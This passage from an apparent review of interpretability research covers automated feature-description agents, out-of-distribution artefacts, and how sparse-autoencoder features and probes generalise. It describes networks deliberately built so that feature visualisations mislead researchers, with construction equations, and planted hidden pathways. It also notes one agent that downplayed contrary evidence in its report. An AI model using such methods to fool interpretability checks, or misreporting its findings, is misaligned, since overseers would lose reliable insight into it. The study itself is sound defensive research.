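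Despite its strong scores, the MAEM still made mistakes. For a vector representing structured lists, it wrote 64 lists, but their items were all political, so the judge took the vector to represent politics. It identified only 42% of concepts from mathematics. A model that describes a direction in words, without writing any examples, did about as well on both kinds of steering vector.

The backdoor results need more caution. A read or write direction can have either sign, and the researchers counted whichever gave the better result, which they could identify only because they already knew the answer. When both signs count equally, the MAEM's success rate on word triggers falls from 69% to 35%.

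The payload result also didn't depend on strongly activating inputs. The MAEM's texts matched the write directions with a cosine of only 0.066, the same as corpus search reaches for a *random* direction. The corpus texts scored higher, at 0.088, but almost never named the payload. The MAEM had evidently learned to turn a direction into text on the right subject, whether or not the text activated the direction. That is useful, but it removes the method's main safeguard, which is that researchers can normally check a generated text by running it through the model. Here that check would have favoured the less informative corpus texts.

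### Agents that write their own test inputs

Researchers can use a fixed list of examples to propose a description of a feature, but not to correct it. Since 2024, they have built agents that propose descriptions and also correct them. An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an early example for vision. MAIA can look up the photographs that activate a unit most, generate new images from a written prompt, edit images, and measure the unit's response to each. It can therefore guess what a unit detects, make a picture that should activate the unit if the guess is right, and revise the guess if the unit doesn't activate. The researchers found MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of human experts.

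Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, applied the idea to SAE features in language models. SAGE works as follows:

1. A language model reads the feature's ten strongest dataset examples and writes four hypotheses. At least one has to concern what should *not* activate the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a short test text and measures the feature's activation.
3. It accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text.
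4. When it has settled every hypothesis, or run out of turns, it reviews the evidence and can ask for more tests. It then combines the accepted hypotheses into a description.

Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and concluded that the feature responds only to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE confirmed this in several programming languages, then checked that "He turned the lock on the door" does not activate the feature.

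The researchers compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 and the same dataset examples for both. They measured generative accuracy, the share of new sentences written from the description that activate the feature to at least half its previous maximum. Averaged over all the models and layers, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The difference was smaller for the simulation score on held-out dataset examples, which was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's method.

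The larger gain was on the score that resembles SAGE's own procedure, which is to write a text and see whether the feature fires. Similarly, descriptions from corpus examples did best at recognising corpus excerpts. A method's results seem to depend heavily on whether the test inputs resemble those it used to find the description.

DAFI, the agent from *From Input to Output* (September 2026), goes further by testing both sides of a description. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to the current description, and other prompts on neighbouring subjects that should not. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the second group that doesn't, then

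input score = 2*AB* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

An extremely vague description can't score well, because *B* would be low. When either share is too low, DAFI narrows the description or adds exceptions, writes new prompts, and tries again for up to ten rounds. It also describes what the feature makes the model output, and tests that description by steering.

On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Most of the difference was in rejecting neighbouring subjects (91.2% against 72.8%). DAFI also used slightly less computation than SAGE. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% on 25 features when the researchers let it run freely, but it used about 18 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI.

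However, DAFI had a big advantage in this comparison. It revised its descriptions until they did well on this same score, and the researchers reported the best round, while SAGE was designed for a different goal.

A high input score also doesn't mean that a description is complete. DAFI tests only what the description mentions and its close neighbours, so a description that is too narrow can still score 100%. For the feature that responds to expressions like "in the" in many languages, one of DAFI's hypotheses mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". It scored 100% on both *A* and *B*, although the strongest activation in DAFI's own scan came from the English "InThe". Also testing whether the description matches held-out dataset examples would have exposed any missing cases that are common in the corpus.

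### Can agents interpret their own experiments?

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They gave each of ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or clinical symptoms, and asked it to find the feature that best represents each concept among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own texts and saw which features responded before submitting one feature per concept. The score averages how prominent the feature is on texts about the concept, how well it separates those texts from similar ones, and how well it steers the model.

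The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while features that experts chose scored 85.6. Kimi K3 came close to the experts' features at separating texts (92.9 against 98.9) but not at steering, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8.

Edge inputs helped Claude Opus 5 find a feature about cats. One candidate looked convincing because it had an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. Opus then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave activations of 44.0 and 24.5. The candidate detected the letters "cat", so Opus rejected it and found the feature that the experts had chosen.

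Agents also designed good tests and then ignored the results. When looking for a Portuguese feature, Opus wrote the same sentence in three languages. The feature it chose activated at 3.8 on the Portuguese version and 4.5 on the English one, which should have ruled it out. When looking for a clinical symptoms feature, GLM-5.2 chose one that activated at 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and treated this response as negligible in its report.

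Agents that wrote more tests did not always do better. Kimi K3 came first with an average of 39 texts per concept, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. The agents differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that extra tests are useless. But an agent's skill at choosing tests and interpreting the results seems to matter more than the number of tests.

### How much do the tests themselves add?

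None of the three studies of SAE features measures how much the self-written tests contribute on their own. Han and colleagues varied only the number of initial hypotheses, and increasing it from 5 to 15 raised the simulation score from 0.648 to 0.667. SAGE differs from Neuronpedia's method in its tests, but it also keeps several hypotheses, calls the language model many more times, and reviews its conclusions. Any of these could account for part of the gain. The main results in *SAEScientist-Bench* compare only agents that wrote tests.

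*From Input to Output* comes closest to answering this question, with an experiment that changed only the evidence DAFI started with. One condition started from Neuronpedia's dataset examples, and the other from a scan of 255,994 vocabulary tokens, each placed alone after the marker that opens a text. These two-token inputs are among the strangest in any of these studies. They are much shorter than ordinary text, and many are fragments that nobody would write on their own.

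| Starting evidence | Input score at first | Input score after revision | Activating prompts that worked, after revision | Neighbouring prompts rejected, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | 82.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Single tokens | 72.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

Dataset examples led to better first descriptions than single tokens did, but the gap shrank from 9.4 points to 2.9 as DAFI tested and revised the descriptions. The choice of starting examples therefore matters less for an agent that can correct its mistakes. The remaining gap was in activating the feature. Descriptions that began with single tokens were at least as good at excluding neighbouring subjects, which is a weaker version of the pattern in the MAEM's results.

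Testing single tokens can also miss a feature entirely. No token in the vocabulary activated one feature on its own. DAFI then put the word "Despite" in front of every token, and 39 of them activated the feature, most strongly in "Despite soundness" and "Despite flawless". Few people would write either phrase. A corpus might show that the feature fires on sentences with "despite", but the scan also showed that these tokens activated the feature only when "Despite" came before them.

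Most of the agents' tests are much less strange than this. "Copycat killer", "won't" and "He turned the lock on the door" are ordinary English, and a large corpus contains all of them. They helped because two descriptions gave different predictions for them, and an agent could write them in seconds instead of searching for them. These studies therefore support testing descriptions on well-chosen near misses. To find out whether edge inputs improve descriptions more than ordinary inputs do, researchers would have to give the same agent the same dataset examples and the same number of tests in two conditions. They would allow only ordinary sentences in one and unusual combinations in the other, then score the descriptions on both kinds of text.

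## When is a response to a strange input only an artefact?

A component may respond to a strange input for reasons unrelated to what it does on ordinary inputs. Part of the network that is inactive on all training data might become active, or many small overlaps between features might add up. The activation would be real and repeatable, but a description based on it would be wrong about ordinary data. This is the strongest objection to testing components on unusual inputs, and much of the evidence for it comes from images optimised to activate a unit.

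### Networks built to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered image classifiers so that the synthetic images generated from them show whatever the builder chooses, while the networks classify photographs almost exactly as before.

Their first method adds a few units to InceptionV1. Suppose that an existing unit F responds to feathers and another unit D responds to doughnuts. The aim is a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when someone optimises an image for it. The researchers trained a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected the units like this:

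B = ReLU(D − *k*E)

C = ReLU(F + *k*E − *k*)

A = B + C

The constant *k* is larger than any activation of D or F. In an invented example, *k* is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 3. E is 1, so B is 0 and C is 8, which makes A equal to F. For a synthetic image with F = 2 and D = 12, E is 0, so B is 12 and C is 0, which makes A equal to D. Optimisation starts from noise and never reaches anything like a photograph, so it only moves towards images of doughnuts.

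The classifier correctly labelled 99.49% of new images. After Geirhos and colleagues changed every unit in the last layer, accuracy on the photograph collection ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also replace D with a filter that contains a fixed picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

Their second method needs no classifier. It works because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers gave each unit an extra term that stays at zero across the range of activations photographs produce. In the classifier ResNet-50, this made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same synthetic image without reducing its accuracy.

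Mildly unusual inputs rarely triggered the added machinery. On 5,878 photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories, the first method left 98.6% of predictions unchanged and the second left all of them unchanged. Using inputs near the training distribution is therefore a good defence against both methods.

This defence does not work against every manipulation. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) retrained the image classifier AlexNet so that two chosen photographs, and any image very close to them, strongly activated all the units in a layer. The training objective also kept the network's outputs close to the original ones. Both the synthetic images and the top dataset examples changed completely, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

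Some of the new images were accurate, though. Units in one layer still ranked photographs in much the same order as before (an average rank correlation of 0.75), so their new images were misleading. In the layer before it, the correlation was −0.28, so the units there had changed and their images should have changed too.

Nanfack and colleagues also studied circuits, which they found by pruning the connections that mattered least to a unit. In the circuit they examined most closely, at least half of the main units in each earlier layer remained after the manipulation. When they kept only 30% of the connections, the unit's original synthetic image came back. Pruning can therefore expose a manipulation that depends on weak connections. But a second attack, aimed at the pruning method, replaced most of the main units in a circuit while barely changing the activations of the circuit's final unit.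 This attack worked less well against several circuits at once.

All of these networks were deliberately sabotaged. They prove that a unit's responses to photographs don't determine its synthetic image, but there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a detector for synthetic images.

### How ordinary networks process synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues therefore ran a test on an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimised ten images for each of ten units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for a photograph of the same class. They then rescaled it:

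path similarity = (*s* − *d*) ÷ (*m* − *d*)

Here *s* is the correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, *m* is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and *d* is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means a synthetic image of a cat activates the layer as a photograph of a cat would, and a value of 0 means its activations are no more like those of a cat photograph than a pizza photograph's are.

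The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. It rose only in the last third, where some increase is expected because the researchers had optimised the images for a unit in the last layer.

The synthetic images might have scored badly just because they were unfamiliar. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated *m* and *d* with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other far more than synthetic images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the gap. This is mildly encouraging for edge inputs, but the test compared unfamiliar photographs with each other, not with familiar ones.

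Low similarity is also weaker evidence of an artefact than it looks, because the measure covers whole layers and most units in a layer have little to do with cats. A synthetic image is supposed to leave out the sofa and the lighting in a cat photo, and that alone will lower its score. Geirhos and colleagues accept some differences in early layers but expect shared parts, such as paws, to appear in the middle ones. A fairer comparison might include only the units that contribute to the target's activation.

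High similarity doesn't prove that a description is right either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might detect only grass, while its synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the similarity test, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

*VITAL* (2025) generates images by matching the distribution of activations that real images produce in the network's intermediate layers, rather than by maximising an activation. It gives more weight to features that matter to the target unit. This should bring synthetic images closer to the paths that real images take through the network. However, like other strong constraints, it may restore the correlations that researchers wanted to break. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar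 concern about constraints designed by hand.

### What two extreme inputs leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other responses. Suppose a researcher knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the activation each produces. If the researcher predicts the midpoint of those two activations for every other input, the error is never more than half the range. No other method can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

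The proof is easy to follow when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit's activation is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0.2 and highest, at 1, when the input is 0.8. One possible unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at 0.8. Another rises from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At an input of 0.5, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

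The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error shrinks to a quarter of the range. The extremes fully determine a constant function or a straight-line function of one input. If researchers know that a unit's response changes slowly enough as the input changes, they can at least tell which extreme a new response will be closer to.

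This worst-case result shows that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. People in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues did far better than chance with synthetic images, so such images are often less misleading for real units than in the worst case.

The theorem also assumes that researchers know only the extremes. A tuning curve, like the one for InceptionV1's curve detector, supplies many values in between. Geirhos and colleagues note that the result extends to top dataset examples, so it is a reason not to rely on extreme activations from either real or synthetic inputs. They recommend synthetic images for exploring what a unit might do, but not for confirming it.

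### Interference that training never corrected

Superposition could produce artefacts in an ordinary network without any sabotage. Suppose that a feature fires when its total exceeds 0.5, and that it overlaps slightly with many other features. Each of the others adds 0.1 or subtracts 0.1 when it is active. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

If an ordinary sentence activates four of the others, their contributions partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.2 in magnitude. If a strange sentence activates 20 of them at random, the total is typically about 0.45, and it will sometimes be large enough to make the feature fire. But an optimiser can choose 20 features that all add 0.1. The total is then 2, four times the threshold, even though the property the feature represents is absent. Training is unlikely to prevent this if the combination never occurs in the data.

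*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes the same mechanism in adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. The researchers varied the amount of superposition in toy networks by changing how rarely each feature occurred. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. In one toy model described by Shi and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, even though the changes were at most a tenth of the size of an average input.

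The evidence from larger networks is weaker. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes experiments on vision transformers and concludes that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis of deep networks found correlations between attacks and interference at the output, but did not recover the features in the intermediate layers.

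Superposition can also create connections that serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these in small networks. A later note in Anthropic's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, demonstrates one in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Helpful and harmful connections appeared at every strength, so a strong connection is not necessarily useful.

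Researchers can also check a component by removing it and seeing whether the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. If it does, the component probably does something useful there, though not necessarily what it did on the strange input. If it doesn't, the component may still matter on inputs too rare to affect the average.

Another check is whether the response recurs on inputs that share the proposed property but differ in everything else. Accidental interference is unlikely to recur on all of them. But if the property's direction overlaps with the component's, every such input will produce the same interference, so this check won't detect it.

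### Forcing activations to unusual values

Interventions can also produce out-of-distribution activations, even when every value comes from an ordinary input. Suppose that two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second neuron's value from the second input into the first gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for nearly every shape of distribution if researchers try enough combinations. The paper also reports that three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, moved activations away from their natural distribution.

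Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the change. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In an example from Grant and colleagues, four numbers feed three units:

Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

Unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

Unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network outputs "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. To change the output from B to A, a researcher adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is the average A state minus the average B state.

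| Input | State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, changed | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but the first B becomes an A only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Checking that a response affects the output can therefore rule out a response that does nothing, but not one that works through a hidden pathway.

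Interventions can also make a correct explanation look wrong. If an attention head normally supplies the answer, removing it should damage the output, but later components sometimes compensate. The removal may also put the network into a state that it never normally reaches, so that it fails for an unrelated reason. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by calculating how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one, without changing any activations. However, this method has to approximate the non-linear parts of the network, and a feature's contribution on one input doesn't show what the network would do without that feature.

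Extreme values can also hide real differences between circuits. A series of toy experiments, which includes *how far can observation take us*, compares candidate circuits in a tiny network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The two best candidates behaved alike even on inputs well outside the training distribution. One followed the full network slightly better than the other when the researchers set nodes inside the circuits to ordinary values, but most candidates passed when they used extreme values.

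The likely reason is saturation. The network uses tanh, which flattens out near 1 for large inputs. If a node's total is 0.5 in one candidate and 1 in another, tanh turns these into 0.46 and 0.76, which are easy to tell apart. If an intervention raises the totals to 10 and 20, both results round to 1.0000. We then learn almost nothing about a circuit from its passing the test. Extreme values outside the circuits were no more useful, because they broke every candidate. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found that two other measures singled out one candidate using only the four ordinary inputs.

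### Looking for a hidden pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers can detect them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. The tasks included choosing between "he" and "she" and between singular and plural verbs.

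Distance from ordinary activations was a poor guide to which successes were artefacts. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked an artefact, meaning a success that needed a planted pathway, as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46, because the artefacts were usually closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes were. This may be because the planted pathways allowed small changes to change the decision. Staying close to ordinary activations therefore reduces the risk of an artefact less than one might expect.

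*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags an activation as unusual if its Mahalanobis distance is above 2. This distance adjusts for how much each direction normally varies. The library then classes the change as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. In Liu and Chen's tests, a version of Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82. The 10% rule also can't separate a hidden pathway from a genuine mechanism, since both can have large effects.

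Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. They record each later neuron's range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while keeping those neurons within their ranges, and calculate

lost share = fall in the model's preference for the answer ÷ typical preference on ordinary prompts

If the typical preference is 4 and the restriction lowers it from 5 to 1, the lost share is 1. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Adding a check for unusual combinations helped in most of these cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. Interference from superposition may well be of the harder kind, where only the combination is unusual,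 since it can come from many features that are each active at an ordinary strength.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their ranges. The one exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where an algorithm searched for a direction that would change the verb while avoiding the most obvious one. Of its 154 successes, 49 appeared to depend on out-of-range neurons. But the test caught no more than 2.6% of the planted artefacts that came from unusual combinations, so the 0.8% figure doesn't show that artefacts are rare.

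Search algorithms seem especially likely to find artefacts because they favour anything that meets the objective, by whatever route. Liu and Chen trained an intervention on the pronoun task in models with planted out-of-range pathways, and 81 to 100% of its successes went through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Optimised prompts and images probably deserve similar suspicion, and a similar penalty might help.

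Researchers could adapt the range test to edge inputs by keeping the neurons *before* the component within their usual ranges. If the component still responds, its response doesn't depend on any earlier neuron being outside its usual range, though it may still depend on an unusual combination. If the response disappears, it could be an artefact or the ordinary mechanism responding to unusually strong activations. For example, a strict limit on earlier neurons might have removed much of the curve detector's very strong response to plain drawings, even though the unit does detect curves.

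## Do sparse autoencoder features keep their meaning on unfamiliar data?

SAE features add another possible source of artefacts because an SAE is a separate network with its own training data, whereas neurons and attention heads are parts of the model. If an SAE feature responds oddly to an edge input, the model may have processed the input unusually, or it may have processed the input normally and the SAE misrepresented a state unlike those it learned from.

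### A boundary that training never fixed

The simplest kind of SAE feature takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer's state, subtracts a threshold, and applies ReLU. The weights, called the feature's encoder direction, and the threshold define a flat boundary in the space of possible states. The feature is active everywhere on one side of this boundary, however far the state is from the training data.

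Suppose that a layer's state has only two numbers, *x* and *y*. The state is (4, 0) on text about cats and (0, 0) on all other text in the SAE's training data. Two SAEs could learn different cat features:

A = ReLU(*x* − 2)

B = ReLU(*x* + *y* − 2)

Each SAE reconstructs the state by multiplying its feature's activation by (2, 0). The table shows the results for the training data and two edge inputs. The error is the distance between the true state and the reconstruction.

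| State | Activation of A | Activation of B | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), cats | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), other text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 4), first edge input | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5.7 |
| (4, −4), second edge input | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5.7 |

SAEs are trained for accurate reconstruction and sparse activations, and A and B do equally well on both. But their responses differ on both edge inputs, even though the model's state is the same whichever SAE the researcher uses. B's response to the first edge input is therefore no evidence that the model associates that input with cats.

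Real training data vary in many more directions, which determines the boundary where data are plentiful but not elsewhere. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards. A feature *separates* a concept if it is active on all of the concept's examples in the data and inactive on the rest. It *approximates* the concept only if it also matches the concept in regions that contain no data. A feature can separate a concept perfectly and still be active across large regions without data.

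A Top-K SAE keeps only the *k* features with the highest scores on each input, so a feature can become inactive just because other features scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SAE features reject unfamiliar inputs and recognise unseen examples of a concept. For each concept, they chose a few features and counted the concept as present when all of them were active. One set of SAEs used a vision model's representations of Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The researchers added artificial representations from outside the range of the real ones. When these made up a fifth of the data, only 2.2% of them activated all the features chosen for a concept. However, the artificial representations pointed in random directions, so they were probably easier to reject than realistic near misses. Choosing features that rejected more of the artificial representations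 also raised the error on real photographs, from 0.041 to 0.066 in SAEs that use ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 in Top-K SAEs.

Researchers tested recognition by training SAEs without any photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and then looking for features that could detect it. In a Top-K SAE that had been trained with tench, a single feature detected it with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. Without tench in training, the best combination of features scored 0.80 in a Top-K SAE and 0.74 in a ReLU SAE. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. When its features were all active, the photograph was nearly always of a tench, but they missed 39% of tench photographs. The absence of this combination was therefore much weaker evidence against a tench than its presence was for one.

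### More active features on misspelled text

SAEs also tend to use more features on unfamiliar text. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so typos could not change how the text split into tokens. They trained SAEs on the same stories, then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing capitals. The number of different features active in a story rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in layer 6.

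Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model infers "spurious concepts" from unfamiliar text. But they assume that the SAE approximates the model's representations well, which may not hold for text with typos. If an SAE has no direction for some new part of the model's state, it may approximate that part with several existing features. Neither the model nor the SAE was trained on typos, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the increase. The researchers got nearly identical results when they repeated their main analyses with SAEs that had different random starting weights, but those SAEs were also trained only on clean stories. An SAE trained on the same model's activations for misspelled stories would be a better control.

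The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos in training, with an SAE trained on chat conversations. They used a version of the MMLU exam designed to exclude questions that models might have memorised. With typos in 75% of words, the model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, and up to 10% more features were active. These results don't show that the extra features correspond to concepts that distracted the model.

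Their best evidence that the features are linked to the model's behaviour comes from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Llama so that its SAE features on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 46% to 7%, so the features must capture something that matters to the model's refusals. However, the method moved many features at once, so it can't confirm what any one of them means.

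The same method raised Llama's accuracy on questions about error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. But accuracy on clean versions of the same passages rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may not have come from correcting how Llama responds to unfamiliar text.

Features can help detect an unfamiliar input even when their descriptions fit it less well. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on several layers of image classifiers, using ImageNet photographs. They compared each new image's features with the average features of the class the classifier predicted. For a vision transformer, this comparison ranked an image of something outside ImageNet's classes as less familiar than an ImageNet photograph 92.4% of the time, averaged over eight datasets. A language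 model labelled each feature from the 25 dataset images that activated it most. These labels matched the unfamiliar images less well than they matched ImageNet photographs.

### Probes on SAE features

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from a model's activations. In most of the direct comparisons in 2025, probes generalised worse when they used a few SAE features instead of raw activations. Some researchers had hoped they would generalise better, because a handful of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental correlations.

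In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example with the text translated or historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Probes on SAE features often did worse than probes on raw activations.

One feature in Gemma 2 9B distinguished English sentences that contain "living room" from other sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have scored very well on English text.

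The SAE probes failed mostly because their relevant features did not generalise, rather than because they also used irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, far less than the change of data had lowered it.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on prompts from other sources, with unseen jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.999. Probes that used around 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new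 prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. Switching from raw activations to the reconstruction lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the new prompts. After fine-tuning on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent that mattered much more on new prompts than on familiar ones.

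In an exchange about the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiments with small sets of features don't really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not lead to probes that generalise better, because a classifier that relies on a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one that relies on many. His argument is a good reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that the SAE's features are wrong. But it doesn't explain the losses from the full reconstruction, where the probe was not limited to a few features.

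Some of the evidence is positive. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that SAE features beat raw activations on most of its tasks and transferred between languages, although Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its probes on raw activations used only a single token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that detect whether a question is answerable and found some that generalised well. In that study, small changes to the training data of a probe on raw activations greatly changed its results on unfamiliar datasets.

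### New combinations of known concepts

Edge inputs that separate two descriptions often combine familiar properties in a new way. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how SAEs and probes handle such combinations. They simulated the data, so they knew every concept's true direction. The data had superposition, and only a few concepts were active in each example.

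In the simplest case, concept 1 appears with concept 2 in the training data, and concept 2 appears with concept 3, but concept 1 never appears with concept 3. A classifier for concept 1 that partly relies on concept 2 can do well in training, then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3.

An SAE's encoder can fail on a new combination of concepts even if it has the right directions. Take the earlier arrangement of three directions at 120 degrees, and suppose each concept appears only alone in training. The encoder measures how far the state extends along each direction. The measurement is 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 both give the right answer every time. If concepts 1 and 2 appear together, the measurement for each is only 0.5. The encoder then detects both with a threshold of 0.3 but misses both with a threshold of 0.6.

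Sparse coding avoids a fixed encoder. For each input, it searches for the activations *h* that minimise

½ × ‖*y* − *Wh*‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of *h*)

where *y* is the layer's state, *W* contains the concepts' directions, and λ sets how strongly to favour sparse activations. If activations can't be negative and λ is small, the search finds concepts 1 and 2 in the example above, each with an activation of about 1.

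In the simulations, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000, so the models' states still contained the information. When sparse coding also had to learn the directions from data, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it was less accurate than the probe with more concepts. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the probe at any number of concepts.

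Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions that SAEs had learned and replaced only the encoder with sparse coding. This hardly helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong. That is a serious problem for tests with edge inputs. If two properties nearly always occur together in an SAE's training data, the SAE may learn a direction that mixes them. An input with only one of the properties may then partially activate the feature, even if the model represents the two separately.

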